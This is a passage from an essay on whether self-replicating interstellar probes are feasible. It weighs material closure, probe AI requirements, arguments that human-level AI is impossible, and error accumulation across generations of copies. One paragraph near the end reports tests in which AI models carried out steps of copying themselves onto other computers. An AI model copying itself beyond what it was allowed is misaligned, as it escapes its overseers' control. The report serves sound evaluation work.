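Information closure has a similar gap. The team estimated that a full description of the factory would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which fits on a present-day phone. Handling unplanned events while running the factory is much harder than storing its description, and the team noted that a lunar factory could leave this to operators on Earth. A probe at another star would have to do it alone. Hein and Baxter, in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018), consider adapting the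 design to the resources it finds there to be the main challenge for the probe's AI.

### A factory for another star

Freitas designed his 1980 probe for that situation. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes his paper as the first quantitative engineering analysis of a complete self-replicating interstellar probe. He started from Project Daedalus, an existing design for a non-replicating, fusion-powered starship, and gave it a seed factory as its payload. NASA's team put the seed's mass at 433 tons, while other accounts give 443 or 450.

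According to the encyclopedia article *Self-replicating spacecraft*, the seed would first spend 500 years making many copies of itself on site to build up manufacturing capacity. The resulting industrial complex would then build new starships, each carrying one seed. This growth alone would take about half of the thousand years that Freitas allowed per generation. According to Ellery, the equipment included excavators, chemical processors and repair robots, as well as balloons and tankers, because most of the starship's mass is fusion fuel that the probe would have to extract from a giant planet's atmosphere.

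The list of 84 elements in NASA's calculation came from this probe. The probe needed full closure more than the other designs did, and its list also made closure the hardest to achieve. However, Freitas based the list on what American industry happened to use, and a designer could shorten it. Borgue and Hein object that neither Freitas nor the Daedalus designers gave a concrete system architecture that would show their ideas to be feasible.

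Borgue and Hein instead asked how much of itself a small probe could copy with existing or near-term technology. Their proposed probe is about the size of a very large suitcase, with 18 square metres of solar panels. A robotic arm scoops up asteroid material. The probe mixes metal powder from a metallic asteroid with a binder from a carbon-rich one, and a 5-kilogram printer lays down the paste, which hardens into metal parts when heated. The arm then assembles the parts.

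The probe can make 47 of the 70 kilograms in their mass breakdown, which they round to 70 per cent. Computers, sensors, solar cells, lasers and most of the wiring come from Earth. They calculate that, on launch costs alone, such a probe becomes cheaper than ordinary ones after about 17 copies. An ordinary probe, which lacks the mining and printing equipment, would weigh 25 kilograms, and each copy still needs 23 kilograms of imported parts, so each copy saves only 2 kilograms. Those masses put the break-even point nearer 23 copies, and slightly heavier electronics would eliminate the saving. They estimate that a probe able to make 90 per cent of its own mass would break even after four copies.

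They thought a partial replicator of this kind could fly within ten years, but concluded that a complete one was not feasible with the AI and 3D printing of 2020.

### Electronics and power

Chips make up little of a probe's mass but account for much of the difficulty of copying it. Borgue and Hein left them out because the machines that can print solar cells and electronics are complex and weigh more than 100 kilograms, more than the whole probe. The probe would have to copy those machines as well, which would require more mining and refining and more precise tools. NASA's team had run into the same problem. Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had estimated that 90 to 96 per cent closure was possible, and the remainder, which engineers nicknamed "vitamin parts", included microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

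Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, proposes replacing chips with vacuum tubes, which need only a handful of materials, such as tungsten, nickel and glass, and much less exacting conditions than solid-state electronics. Tubes are bulky, so he would arrange them as analogue neural networks to use fewer of them. The proposal shortens the list of parts considerably but gives up computing power. Today's AI runs on some of the most intricate chips ever made. If a probe needs something comparable, its makers will have to choose between electronics that the probe can copy and electronics good enough to run it.

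He argues more broadly that motors and circuits are the two essential components, since a robot is an arrangement of motors controlled by a computer. A machine that can print both from local materials could therefore make any other robot, including miners and more printers. He proposes supplying the materials chemically. Carbon monoxide, for instance, turns nickel into a gas at about 55 °C and iron into another at 175 °C under high pressure, and each gas can later yield its pure metal. He would extract metals from their oxides with an electric current in molten calcium chloride.

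By 2022 Ellery's group had printed a working electric motor, though the motor had wound coils and needed some assembly by hand. The group had also deposited molten aluminium directly on silicone plastic, a step towards printing wiring and insulation together, and had used an earlier motor to make a pair of jointed panels assemble themselves. It had not yet printed a vacuum tube. Ellery wrote that suitable raw materials should exist in every star system, but the group had not made its motor from them.

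Power is another difficulty for a probe that leaves its star. Sunlight near Jupiter is less than a twentieth as strong as near the Earth, and between the stars solar panels are useless. Borgue and Hein rejected nuclear power because asteroids contain only 0.1 to 0.35 parts per million of the radioactive elements it needs. They therefore confined their probe to the Solar System. A factory orbiting close to another star could use starlight, but the probe would still need power for the voyage.

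In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, Ellery (2025) suggests that a probe could build reactors from lunar material on the model of Magnox, an early British type that runs on unenriched uranium. The probe would not need an enrichment plant, but it would still have to mine the uranium. Average soil from the lunar plains contains about 0.8 parts per million of uranium, so extracting one ton of uranium would take more than a million tons of soil, unless the probe found a richer deposit.

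The table sets the demonstrations that these authors describe beside what a full replicator would still require.

| Task | Demonstrated | Only designed or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly | Robots that join prefabricated parts into copies of themselves | A factory that assembles all its own machines |
| Mining | Two spacecraft that collected asteroid samples | Continuous mining in almost no gravity |
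| Making structural parts | A plastics printer on the International Space Station; an object printed from meteorite metal | A printer on an asteroid that makes its own feedstock |
| Motors | A printed motor with wound coils and some manual assembly | A motor printed whole from asteroid material |
| Electronics | Chips and solar cells made on Earth | Printed vacuum-tube circuits |

Ellery calls self-replicating probes imminent and, like Tipler, treats human technology as typical of other species. The demonstrations show that several of the steps are possible separately, but they are much weaker evidence for closure, which depends on all the steps supplying one another. A prototype motor is also weak evidence for a claim about every civilisation in the Galaxy.

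### The argument from living cells

NASA's team reported a quick reply to these doubts in its simplest form: living organisms are machines, so the Earth's biosphere already proves that machines can reproduce. Tipler's appeal to human beings was a version of this argument.

A bacterium makes all its own parts, including its ribosomes, from simple chemicals around it, and bacteria have copied themselves this way for billions of years. So no law of physics prevents matter from organising other matter into a complete copy of itself.

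A probe, however, would have to drill into rock, smelt ore, make electronics and build a copy that can fly to another star. A bacterium does none of this and lives in water, at moderate temperatures, among molecules that drift within its reach. Its closure also depends on its environment. Organisms are well matched to the Earth because they evolved here, but NASA's team calculated for comparison that full closure for a human body would take more than 107,000 kilograms of lunar soil per kilogram of body, about 36 times the figure for the 84-element machine. A probe would have to cope with whatever asteroid it found, although Ellery argues that the same chemistry should produce broadly similar asteroids around other stars.

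Human industry is better evidence than the cell. It mines, smelts and makes chips, and it builds all the machines it uses to do so. NASA's team described an industrialised nation as a self-replicating organism of people and machines, and considered it clear that the world economy can make all its own parts. So closure in matter and energy is possible for technology as well as for biology. Nobody has shown that it is still possible for a system of a few hundred tons that operates without people on an unfamiliar celestial body.

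The size of the smallest closed factory matters more for the cost of the probes than for the Hart–Tipler argument. If that factory weighs a million tons rather than 433, Tipler's figure of three billion dollars is far too low, but a civilisation with millions of years to spare might still launch one. If no closed factory is small enough to launch, neither machines nor Hart's living settlers could spread. The settlers could supply the labour and judgement, but they would still need mines, furnaces and some way to make electronics before they could build another ship.

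## Whether sufficiently capable AI can be built at all

A factory that can make all its own parts still needs something to run it. Tipler assumed this would be a machine of human-level intelligence, but several philosophers and scientists have argued that nobody will ever build one. Whether that would explain the absence of probes depends on how much intelligence a probe needs.

### How much intelligence a probe needs

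Bacteria can copy themselves without planning because natural selection has fitted their chemistry to the places they live in, and those that end up somewhere unsuitable usually die. The designers of a probe cannot run billions of years of trial and error at its destination, so they must either foresee what it will meet there or make it able to work out what to do.

Some of the mission requires little intelligence. Ellery, in *Hybrid Symbolic-Neural Approaches to Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Missions*, thinks that fixed rules and standard algorithms could handle the voyage. One such algorithm, the Kalman filter, estimates a craft's position by combining a prediction with noisy measurements.

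Repairs during the journey are harder. The design for Daedalus, the starship on which Freitas based his probe, included free-flying robots that would replace broken modules with spares. Ellery argues in the lecture slides *Hybrid AI for Interstellar Missions* (2023) that a starship could not realistically carry a stock of spare modules and would instead need a workshop able to make any component on demand from about ten basic materials. It would also need enough intelligence to interpret faults and schedule the work.

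The hardest part begins on arrival, where Ellery expects a probe to need "near-human level capabilities" to explore without help. After surveying the site, a replicating probe also has to dig, refine and build, and this work keeps changing the site.

Hein and Baxter sort interstellar probes into four types by what their AI must do. An Explorer carries out a planned mission in a system that astronomers have already studied, while a Philosopher sets its own research programme. A Founder builds on a large scale, for example a habitat for settlers. An Ambassador deals with aliens. They conclude that most missions need only narrow AI, which is good at particular tasks, but that the Founder's tasks may require general abilities.

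They discuss self-replication under the Philosopher probe, but in their list of tasks only the Founder identifies resources, designs things, processes materials, builds and tests. A replicating probe has to do all of these, so by their scheme it belongs with the probes that may need general intelligence.

To compare different AIs, they use a measure that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel called pragmatic general intelligence. Leaving out the time allowed for each goal, an agent's score is

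Π = Σ *ν*(*μ*) × *γ*(*g*, *μ*) × *V*(*μ*, *g*)

where *ν*(*μ*) is the weight given to an environment *μ*, *γ*(*g*, *μ*) the weight given to a goal *g* in that environment, and *V*(*μ*, *g*) how well the agent can expect to achieve the goal there. The sum runs over all environments and goals. For an Explorer trained only on the Solar System, Hein and Baxter take *V* to be close to zero anywhere very different, so its score falls towards zero as its destinations become less like home.

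Self-replicating probes could spread even if most of them failed. Suppose a probe can use the asteroids at only one star in ten to copy itself. If each successful probe sends out 20 copies, two of them succeed on average, and the number of working probes doubles with every generation. More generally, Ellery says expansion continues as long as the replication rate exceeds the failure rate. A civilisation could make up for mediocre AI by sending more copies, if its probes could handle some common type of asteroid.

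The probe could also use manufacturing methods that require fewer decisions. Hein and Baxter give the example of sintering, or heating a powder until it fuses, which works on many kinds of rock and dust. High-purity metals each need a specialised process, and the probe would have to choose the right one for the material it found. Sintered parts may be weaker, however, so the probe might have to be heavier and cruder.

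Tipler's human-level standard is therefore probably too high for the simplest replicator, which could be excellent at mining and metalworking but incompetent at everything else. But the standard cannot be much lower. Hein and Baxter point out that complex systems produce surprises, which take improvisation and creativity to resolve, and a self-replicating factory is a very complex system. The required capability is somewhere between that of a bacterium and that of a team of engineers, and nobody has shown where.

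### Contact with the physical world

Ellery doubts that the AI of recent years is the right kind for this work. His 2025 paper on technosignatures argues that large language models suit the human social world but not the larger physical one, because they do not learn by sensing things and acting on them. A model may use the word "ore" correctly without linking it to anything a camera records or a drill hits. Philosophers and computer scientists call making such links "symbol grounding".

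He also criticises neural networks more broadly, including language models. Universe Today's *Can the Computer for an Interstellar Mission Stay Sane?* quotes him as saying that these networks need large sets of training data and cannot learn from single examples, and data from other stars will be scarce. He does not expect a system trained on missions in the Solar System to work well around another star, and he reports that his group has had trouble with this kind of transfer learning.

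The older alternative is symbolic AI, which reasons by logic from explicit rules. It can work with little data but tends to fail when a situation falls outside its rules. Ellery favours hybrids, and in his slides he describes the knowledge-based neural network as particularly promising. Programmers first write down what they know as rules, for instance that a dense and magnetic rock probably contains nickel. A translator program turns these rules into connections in a neural network and sets the connection strengths so that the network follows the rules from the start. Training on new data then adjusts the strengths, and another program can extract the revised rules. Such a network should need fewer examples because it starts with built-in rules, which also limit its later behaviour.

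Hein and Baxter suggest a more ambitious design, a Gödel machine. This program searches for proofs that a change to its own code would increase its expected reward, and makes the change once it finds one. It could in principle adapt to any environment and even rewrite its goals. But a proof about an asteroid is only as reliable as the machine's mathematical description of the asteroid, and the search for a useful proof might take longer than the mission.

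Ellery concludes that current AI may be good enough for a flyby, and that anything more will probably fail unless researchers learn to combine AI's narrow skills and come to understand how intelligence works. He does not claim that capable AI is impossible, but his conclusion is in tension with his earlier claim that self-replicating probes are imminent, because a probe cannot replicate without an adequate mind.

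The objection to language models is weaker than when he first made it, because developers have since connected such models to cameras and robot arms. The shortage of data from other stars will last longer, since nobody can collect much of it before the first probe arrives. But if Ellery is right that asteroids around other stars resemble ours, much of what a probe learns in our solar system will still apply there.

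### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Other writers do claim that sufficiently capable AI is impossible, and their oldest argument comes from mathematical logic. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved a limit on formal systems, which derive theorems from axioms by fixed rules. Suppose such a system, *F*, is consistent, is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and has axioms that a program could list. Then there is a true statement of arithmetic that *F* cannot prove. Gödel showed how to construct one, which is in effect a coded form of the sentence "*F* does not prove this statement."

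The philosopher J. R. Lucas turned this into an argument about minds in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), and the physicist Roger Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994):

1. Everything a computer can prove follows from some formal system *F*.
2. If *F* is consistent, the computer cannot prove the Gödel statement of *F*.
3. A human mathematician can see that this statement is true.
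4. So no computer can match a human mathematician.

Critics mostly attack the third premise. Both the mathematician and the computer can prove that the Gödel statement is true if *F* is consistent. To conclude that the statement is true, the mathematician must also know that *F* is consistent. Claiming to know this may be reasonable for a short list of familiar axioms, but a program able to imitate a mathematician would be enormously complicated, and nobody could tell whether it was consistent. Hilary Putnam made this reply in 1960. Mathematicians also make mistakes, and the theorem does not apply to a reasoner that sometimes contradicts itself.

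Penrose tried to repair the argument by supposing that a mathematician knows that her reasoning is sound and that *F* captures all of it. She could then infer that *F* is consistent and that its Gödel statement is true. But *F* cannot prove that statement, which contradicts the supposition that *F* captures all her reasoning. David Chalmers replied in 1995 that believing one's own reasoning to be perfectly sound leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not one is a machine. If so, Penrose's contradiction is no evidence that the mathematician is not a machine.

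Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, they would have ruled out only a computer with human mathematical insight. Penrose inferred that the brain uses a physical process that no computer can simulate, but an artefact could use the same process. A probe also doesn't need to recognise the truth of Gödel statements to smelt iron, so the argument leaves capable AI possible, whether or not it runs on a computer.

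Gödel's theorem does not stop machines from improving. Hein and Baxter cite a proof by the logician John Myhill that there can be a line of machines in which each one builds a successor that can prove more than its builder can. The theorem still limits every machine in the line, and the line as a whole if one fixed program governs it, but later machines can reason far better than the first.

Logic and computer science contain many other such limits, and *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) surveys dozens of them. Several restrict what anyone can prove or predict about an AI. For instance, Hein and Baxter use a theorem related to Gödel's to argue that a probe could not in general prove that a more powerful alien AI is safe. Such results might make a civilisation nervous about building capable AI, but they do not show that building it is impossible.

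### Minds as complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue against the possibility of human-level AI. The University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022) announced the first edition of their book and contrasted it with Elon Musk's 2020 forecast that AI would surpass human intelligence within five years. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, a reader who looked for the best book-length technical case against imminent, world-ending AI chose Landgrebe and Smith's.

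The second edition, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025), keeps the core claim that an AI able to equal or exceed human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. Landgrebe and Smith give two premises:

1. Human intelligence is a capability of the brain and central nervous system, which form a complex dynamic system.
2. Nobody can model systems of this sort mathematically in a way that allows them to operate inside a computer.

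A complex dynamic system, in this sense, has many parts that keep changing one another, as the weather and an economy do. Physicists can write exact equations for a planet's orbit, but nobody has equations that predict what a particular brain will do next year, and there may never be any.

The conclusion depends on a third premise, that a machine can match human intelligence only by running a model of the system that produces it. Engineers often match what a natural system does without modelling it. An aeroplane flies without imitating a bird's muscles, and a chess program beats every human player although it contains no model of a human player's brain. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that chess is a closed world with fixed rules, whereas human intelligence copes with open situations that no set of equations or training data covers. The point about chess is reasonable, but it makes their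 claim a prediction about which tasks machines will master, and tests can provide evidence against it.

The word "model" can also mean either a simulation that predicts exactly what one brain will do or a machine that is intelligent. The simulation would have to follow that brain in great detail, and small errors would soon ruin the forecast. An intelligent machine does not need this accuracy, because it only has to behave like some competent mind. Two human engineers can each repair a pump, for example, even though they cannot predict each other's thoughts.

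As stated, the argument rules out AI that runs on a computer and equals or exceeds human intelligence. It would therefore rule out capable AI only if a probe needs human-level intelligence. One might extend it to the probe's surroundings by arguing that a machine cannot act sensibly without an adequate model of its environment. That would be a serious obstacle to terraforming a planet, which Hein and Baxter also consider enormously complex and hard to predict. It matters much less on an asteroid, which has no weather or living things and where the probe can usually stop and measure again.

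### Learning as an intractable problem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues offer what they describe as a formal proof that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". They write that any AI built in the short run is at best a decoy. Iris van Rooij, the lead author and a cognitive scientist, told the trade magazine Computable that there will never be enough computing power to reach human-level general intelligence by machine learning.

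They treat machine learning as a search problem. The learner receives examples of situations, each paired with the ways a person might behave in it. From these it has to find a program, no larger than some set size, that also behaves suitably in new situations. The argument then runs as follows:

1. To build human-level AI by machine learning, one must solve this problem.
2. The problem is NP-hard, even if the program only has to approximate human behaviour.
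3. No method solves NP-hard problems in a practical time once they become large.
4. So nobody can build human-level AI by machine learning.

A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also provide a fast method for thousands of other problems, for which decades of work have produced none. Almost all computer scientists believe that no such method exists. With every known method, the time needed for the worst cases grows so quickly with the size of the problem that faster computers hardly help. For example, there are 2ⁿ possible programs of *n* bits, so a learner that had to try them all could manage programs only 20 bits longer on a computer a million times faster.

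If the argument worked, it would explain the missing probes well. Even a civilisation a million years older than ours, with much bigger computers, would be hardly any closer to building capable AI. The obstacle would also be the same for every civilisation, so Hart's objection would not apply to it.

Michael Guerzhoy's *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) identifies the flaw in the second premise. The paper it criticises discusses human behaviour in its abstract and informal introduction, but the proof in its appendix covers any distribution of situations and behaviours that a reasonably fast program could generate. Some of these distributions have no pattern that could be detected in practice, as if every response had been encrypted with a strong cipher, so nobody could learn them from examples. This does not show that human behaviour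 is equally hard to learn.

The no-free-lunch theorems, which also appear in *Impossibility Results in AI*, have the same limitation. They show that no learning method beats any other on average over all possible problems. Most of those problems belong to worlds without regularities, but probes would be travelling through a world that has regularities.

According to a summary in Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch journal of language studies, the problem is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". The headline claim omits this condition. A designer who already knows something about how minds or environments work can restrict the search to suitable kinds of program, as in Ellery's hybrids, which start from written rules. Children also begin with a great deal of evolved structure. Van Rooij and colleagues might answer that nobody now knows which structure to build in, but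 that doesn't prove a civilisation couldn't find out in a million years.

Guerzhoy thinks any proof in the style of van Rooij and colleagues' faces fundamental barriers. To repair theirs, someone would have to state mathematically what distinguishes human behaviour from arbitrary behaviour, then show that human behaviour is still too hard to learn. He does not claim to have shown that human-level AI is achievable, and he agrees with them that nobody has proved it inevitable.

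Even a repaired theorem would rule out only using learning from examples to build AI that behaves like a human. A probe doesn't need to imitate people. It could learn to refine metal through practice, measuring its success by the purity of the product.

### The argument from the brain

All these arguments must account for the human brain, a physical system that already has the abilities supposedly out of reach. Human brains direct the mining, smelting, building and repair that a replicating factory depends on. Each is made of ordinary matter, weighs about 1.5 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts. *Xenology*, a book on extraterrestrial life, makes the general claim that reasoning is a property of highly organised, complex patterns, and that it hardly matters whether they are biological or artificial.

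Anyone who holds that capable AI is impossible must therefore explain why no artefact could have whatever makes the brain intelligent. One explanation is that the mind is not physical, which denies the starting point. Another, from Penrose, is that the brain uses physics no computer can simulate, but engineers could in principle build a device that uses the same physics. A third is that intelligence requires living cells. Nobody has identified anything in cells that would make this true, and a civilisation able to engineer living tissue could meet that requirement anyway.

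The brain is weaker evidence that anyone can build such a thing. Evolution took about four billion years to produce a human brain, and each brain needs about twenty years of growing up among other people before it can run a factory. A human-made equivalent might also be very heavy. Hein and Baxter estimate that a spacecraft with the computing power of a human brain would weigh dozens to hundreds of tons in the 2050s. The upper end is comparable to the mass of Freitas's entire seed factory, and the probe would have to copy the computer along with everything else.

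A civilisation that failed to build artificial minds might try sending the seedships that Hein and Baxter discuss, which would carry frozen embryos or stored genetic data and raise the first settlers at the destination. But this demands more of AI than mining does, because the ship has to prepare a habitat before the children are born and then bring them up without any adults. Hein and Baxter report the palaeoanthropologist Ian Tattersall's prediction that a group of children left without adults would develop pathologically and die out. If capable AI is impossible, a civilisation would therefore have to send living crews.

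The argument from the brain makes it very unlikely that a universal law rules out capable artefacts. It is a much weaker argument against the idea that building one is extremely difficult, which might stop most civilisations. But the difficulty would explain an empty Galaxy only if it stopped all of them, including any that had millions of years to keep trying.

### Capability without consciousness

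A self-replicating probe has to recognise ore, detect when a furnace is overheating and change its plan when a drill breaks. Each task consists of responding correctly to information, and an observer could check whether the probe manages it without knowing whether the probe feels anything. People who doubt that machines can think often mean that machines cannot be conscious, which is different from saying that they cannot do these tasks.

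John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment from 1980, separates performance from understanding. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rule book for manipulating Chinese characters. His replies are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough to make a computer understand anything. He assumed good performance, so his argument cannot show that a machine will perform badly. Ellery accepts Searle's conclusion for programs like ChatGPT, whose symbols have no connection to the world, but thinks that sensors and actuators could give a machine's symbols meaning.

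Consciousness could still matter if it performs a function that capable AI needs. Some scientists think that it lets the brain apply many specialised processes to a new problem, an ability that a probe among unfamiliar asteroids would need. A proof that machines cannot be conscious would also rule out capable AI if no unconscious mechanism could provide this ability. But that would have to be shown separately, and machines already do many things that once seemed to require a conscious mind, such as playing chess and translating between languages.

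### What current systems can do

The Hart–Tipler argument does not require humans to have built capable AI yet. If humans do build it, that will prove that no law of nature forbids it. The lack of success so far is little evidence that it is impossible, since the first electronic computers are less than a century old.

METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports a horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, compared with about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023. METR warns that its present tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

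Two features of the measure limit what it implies for probes. The tasks are mostly software work, where mistakes do little harm and the computer reports errors at once. A 50 per cent success rate is also very low for a long chain of work. If a model were equally likely to fail in each hour, a system with a 16-hour horizon would finish a 160-hour job only about once in a thousand attempts. Real systems can check their work and try again, so they should do better than this, but a probe might have to keep a factory going for centuries.

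ARC-AGI-3 tests more directly how a system handles unfamiliar surroundings. It puts the system into small game-like environments without instructions, and the system has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. Humans can solve all of the environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI system scored about 0.5 per cent. In September the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes information between the model and the test. The model scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing its working memory.

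The lower score is the fair comparison between models, because the foundation gives every model the same standard harness. The higher one is relevant to a probe, because its makers would surely fit it with the best supporting software they had. Both scores count against Hein and Baxter's assumption about their Explorer that neural networks fail outside their training data. But the test environments are small and digital, and they respond immediately, whereas on an asteroid it may take months before there is any sign that the chosen process was wrong.

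Planetary rovers provide the closest experience of machines doing physical work in unfamiliar places. *Artificial Ambassadors*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the Mars rover Perseverance has driven 347.7 metres without human supervision and has evaluated its own driving over 88.7 per cent of its route. People on Earth still help plan the route. The Planetary Report, the Planetary Society's magazine, describes a proposed Moon rover, ENDURANCE-R, that would rely on its own intelligence to cover up to 2,000 kilometres in three years, more than 50 times the rate of NASA's latest Mars rover. These machines drive and take measurements, but a self-replicating probe would also have to mine, refine and manufacture, and repair the equipment it used for that work.

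The UK AI Security Institute has found that AI models can already carry out many of the separate steps of copying themselves onto other computers in controlled tests. This is far easier than what a probe must do, because the probe must also build the computer. A one-terabyte program takes about 17 minutes to copy at a gigabyte a second if another suitable computer is available, but making that computer requires mines, refineries, chip factories and power stations that people run. In von Neumann's terms, the software does the copier's job, and human industry remains the constructor. Tipler's 2007 forecast included both programs with human-level intelligence and computers that could copy themselves and those programs. We can infer little about the prospects for such computers from progress on the programs.

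These results weaken some of the impossibility claims more than others. Landgrebe and Smith's argument depends on the premise that one must model the brain to match what it does, which is hard to maintain when AI models complete many hours of skilled work without simulating a brain. The results also make it less plausible that learning from data can never produce more than decoys, though van Rooij and colleagues could call a system a decoy whatever it scored. Test scores cannot refute van Rooij and colleagues' theorem or Gödel's. They bear only on whether van Rooij and colleagues' theorem describes the problem that engineers face.

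A commenter in the forum discussion *AGI Fermi Paradox* (2024) thought it highly unlikely that alien AI is missing because general intelligence is hard to make, given how easily humans had built systems that seemed nearly human-level. For work done on a computer, that judgement looks better now than it did in 2024. It does not extend to running a mine and factory unattended for a thousand years, which no one has yet tried to make a machine do.

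## Copying errors, hostile copies and gaps in the spread

A machine that could run a mine and a factory unattended would still have to do so at star after star. Crossing the Galaxy in hops of ten light-years takes 10,000 generations of probes. The probes could fail to reach Earth if the copies deteriorated, if some began to consume the others, or if the spread bypassed whole regions.

### Copies that get worse

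*Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (Kowald, 2016) bases its explanation for the missing probes on cell biology. Ribosomes make a cell's proteins and are partly made of protein themselves, so a ribosome that makes mistakes also produces faulty ribosomes. If ribosomes are accurate enough, the error rate settles at a stable level, and living cells normally stay in this range. Below a critical accuracy, each generation of ribosomes is worse than the last, until the cell can no longer make proteins. This is an error catastrophe, in which a line of copies breaks down because errors build up faster than correction or selection removes them.

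A probe's factory has the same weakness, because its tools make the next factory's tools. A lathe that cuts slightly inaccurately will make parts for another lathe, which may be even less accurate. Kowald points out that this can happen even if no bits change in the probe's computers.

In what he calls a toy model, each probe has a functional status *S*, which is 1 for the original and falls with each generation *n*. The time *T* that a probe needs to build its successor grows as *S* falls:

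*S*(*n*) = *q*ⁿ

*T*(*n*) = *k* / (*S*(*n*) − *S_d*)

Here *q* is the share of its parent's function that each copy keeps, *S_d* is the level of function at which a probe can no longer build a successor, and *k* sets the overall pace. Kowald sets *q* at 0.95, so each copy loses 5 per cent, and *S_d* at 0.1. With *k* at 425, building takes about 500 years at first. In his model, stars are 5 light-years apart and probes fly at 1 per cent of the speed of light, so each flight also takes 500 years.

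Building a new probe takes about 850 years by the tenth generation and 15,000 by the fortieth. The probes cover the first 100 light-years in 29,000 years, but the next 100 take another 114,000. At about the 45th generation *S* drops below 0.1, and the expansion stops some 225 light-years from home. Ten thousand civilisations that each expanded this far would reach only about 6 per cent of a galactic disc 1,000 light-years thick, so Earth would probably lie outside all of their ranges.

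That distance depends heavily on values Kowald chose for illustration. Barlow's probes make hops of up to 100 light-years, so 45 hops could take them 4,500 light-years. If each copy lost 0.01 per cent of its function instead of 5 per cent, the line would last about 23,000 generations, enough to cross the Galaxy even in five-light-year hops. The model also has no critical accuracy, since the line eventually fails at every value of *q* below one. Kowald accepts that a probe able to copy itself for ever is possible, but argues separately that nobody would choose to build one.

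Kowald guesses, from the lifespans of long-lived animals and allowing for a cure for ageing, that the makers of a probe would live a few thousand years at most, wherever they evolved. Even if its copies were perfect, a probe would need 40,000 years to reach a star 200 light-years away. Nearby outposts could send their makers discoveries or early warning of an attack, but distant ones would report long after their makers had died. Since every civilisation has limited resources, he expects the makers to prefer a probe that copies itself quickly over one that can do so indefinitely.

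Copying is fastest at an intermediate accuracy. If accuracy is too low, the factory works badly or never finishes a probe. If it is very high, the factory rejects more parts and needs extra checking equipment, which it must also copy. Kowald puts this optimum below the critical accuracy, the level just high enough for a design to last for ever, because makers who don't require that durability can save time by giving it up. They might accept somewhat slower copying so that the second generation can still reproduce, but they would still choose an accuracy below the critical level.

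But he only sketches this curve, and his argument doesn't establish where the critical accuracy falls on it. Bad parts also waste time, because machines built from them work slowly and break down. The fastest design might therefore already be accurate enough to last.

### Correcting instructions and tools

A copying error can also end a line outright. Suppose that each copy has a 99 per cent chance of being sound and that a faulty one leaves no descendants. A line with one copy per generation then has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 generations and a 0.004 per cent chance of surviving 1,000. It would need copying that was 99.99 per cent reliable to have a 37 per cent chance of lasting the 10,000 generations of a galactic crossing.

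These odds improve greatly once the line branches, just as a spread can survive failure at most stars. If every sound probe makes two copies, the number of sound probes nearly doubles each generation, while the faulty ones die out. Branching also answers Peacock (2018), who suggests in *Fermi and Lotka* that the share of probes surviving a long series of hazards would fall as an inverse power of the number of hazards. He does not model this decline, and doubling easily outpaces it. If the share fell as the inverse square, about 190 million of the 275 billion lines produced by 38 doublings would still survive.

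Selection among copies works only if some are as good as their parent. In Kowald's model every copy is worse, so if a hundred copies have each lost 5 per cent, picking the best one does not help.

Instructions are easy to copy perfectly. NASA's team estimated that the description of its lunar factory would take 272 billion bits. If one bit in a million went wrong at each copying, a single copy would contain about 272,000 errors. But a probe could carry five copies, take the majority reading of each bit, and rewrite all five to match. A bit would then be lost only if at least three copies got it wrong. At the same error rate, and if errors are independent, the chance of even one wrong bit in 10,000 generations is about 3 per cent. The parent can also compare its offspring's description with its own master copy before launch. Wiley suggests a simple checksum, a short number calculated from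 the whole description. Almost any change to the description would alter this number, so a mutated probe would fail to start.

Wiley also compares probes with cells. Exploring the Galaxy would take about 100 billion copies, whereas a human body goes through some 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never develop cancer. The comparison is reassuring about the danger Wiley was discussing, that probes might multiply out of control. It doesn't address Kowald's worn-out probes, which are more like ageing, since people who never develop cancer still age.

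None of these checks keeps a lathe accurate. A perfect description may specify a shaft 20 millimetres wide, but a factory with a worn gauge will accept one of 20.1 millimetres. The factory needs a standard that does not come from its parent's tools. Atoms of a given element emit light at the same wavelengths at every star, so a probe could calibrate its gauges against those wavelengths. Inaccurate tools can also make more accurate ones. A machinist who grinds three metal plates against one another in pairs wears down their high spots until all three are flat. Human machine tools have become far more precise over the past two centuries, although each generation made the next.

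People guided that improvement by noticing faults, tracing their causes and changing the design. Without people on board, a probe would need an AI that could do the same. Such an AI could prevent this kind of decay if it could also test and replace the chips it runs on. A probe that only followed fixed instructions would be much more likely to wear out as Kowald describes.

Kowald's explanation must hold for every civilisation, because a single one with accurate enough probes could fill the Galaxy. He thinks it does, since all living things die and all budgets are limited. But mortal makers can still care about the distant future, and makers that are machines may have no natural lifespan. Hart's objection to explanations based on alien behaviour therefore also applies to Kowald's.

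### Copies that prey on one another

A copying error might leave a probe working but change what it does. Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand proposed in 2005 that some copies would mutate into predators and consume other probes. A probe contains refined metal and finished parts, so dismantling one could take less energy than mining an asteroid. If the predators spread, they might leave too few probes for anyone to notice.

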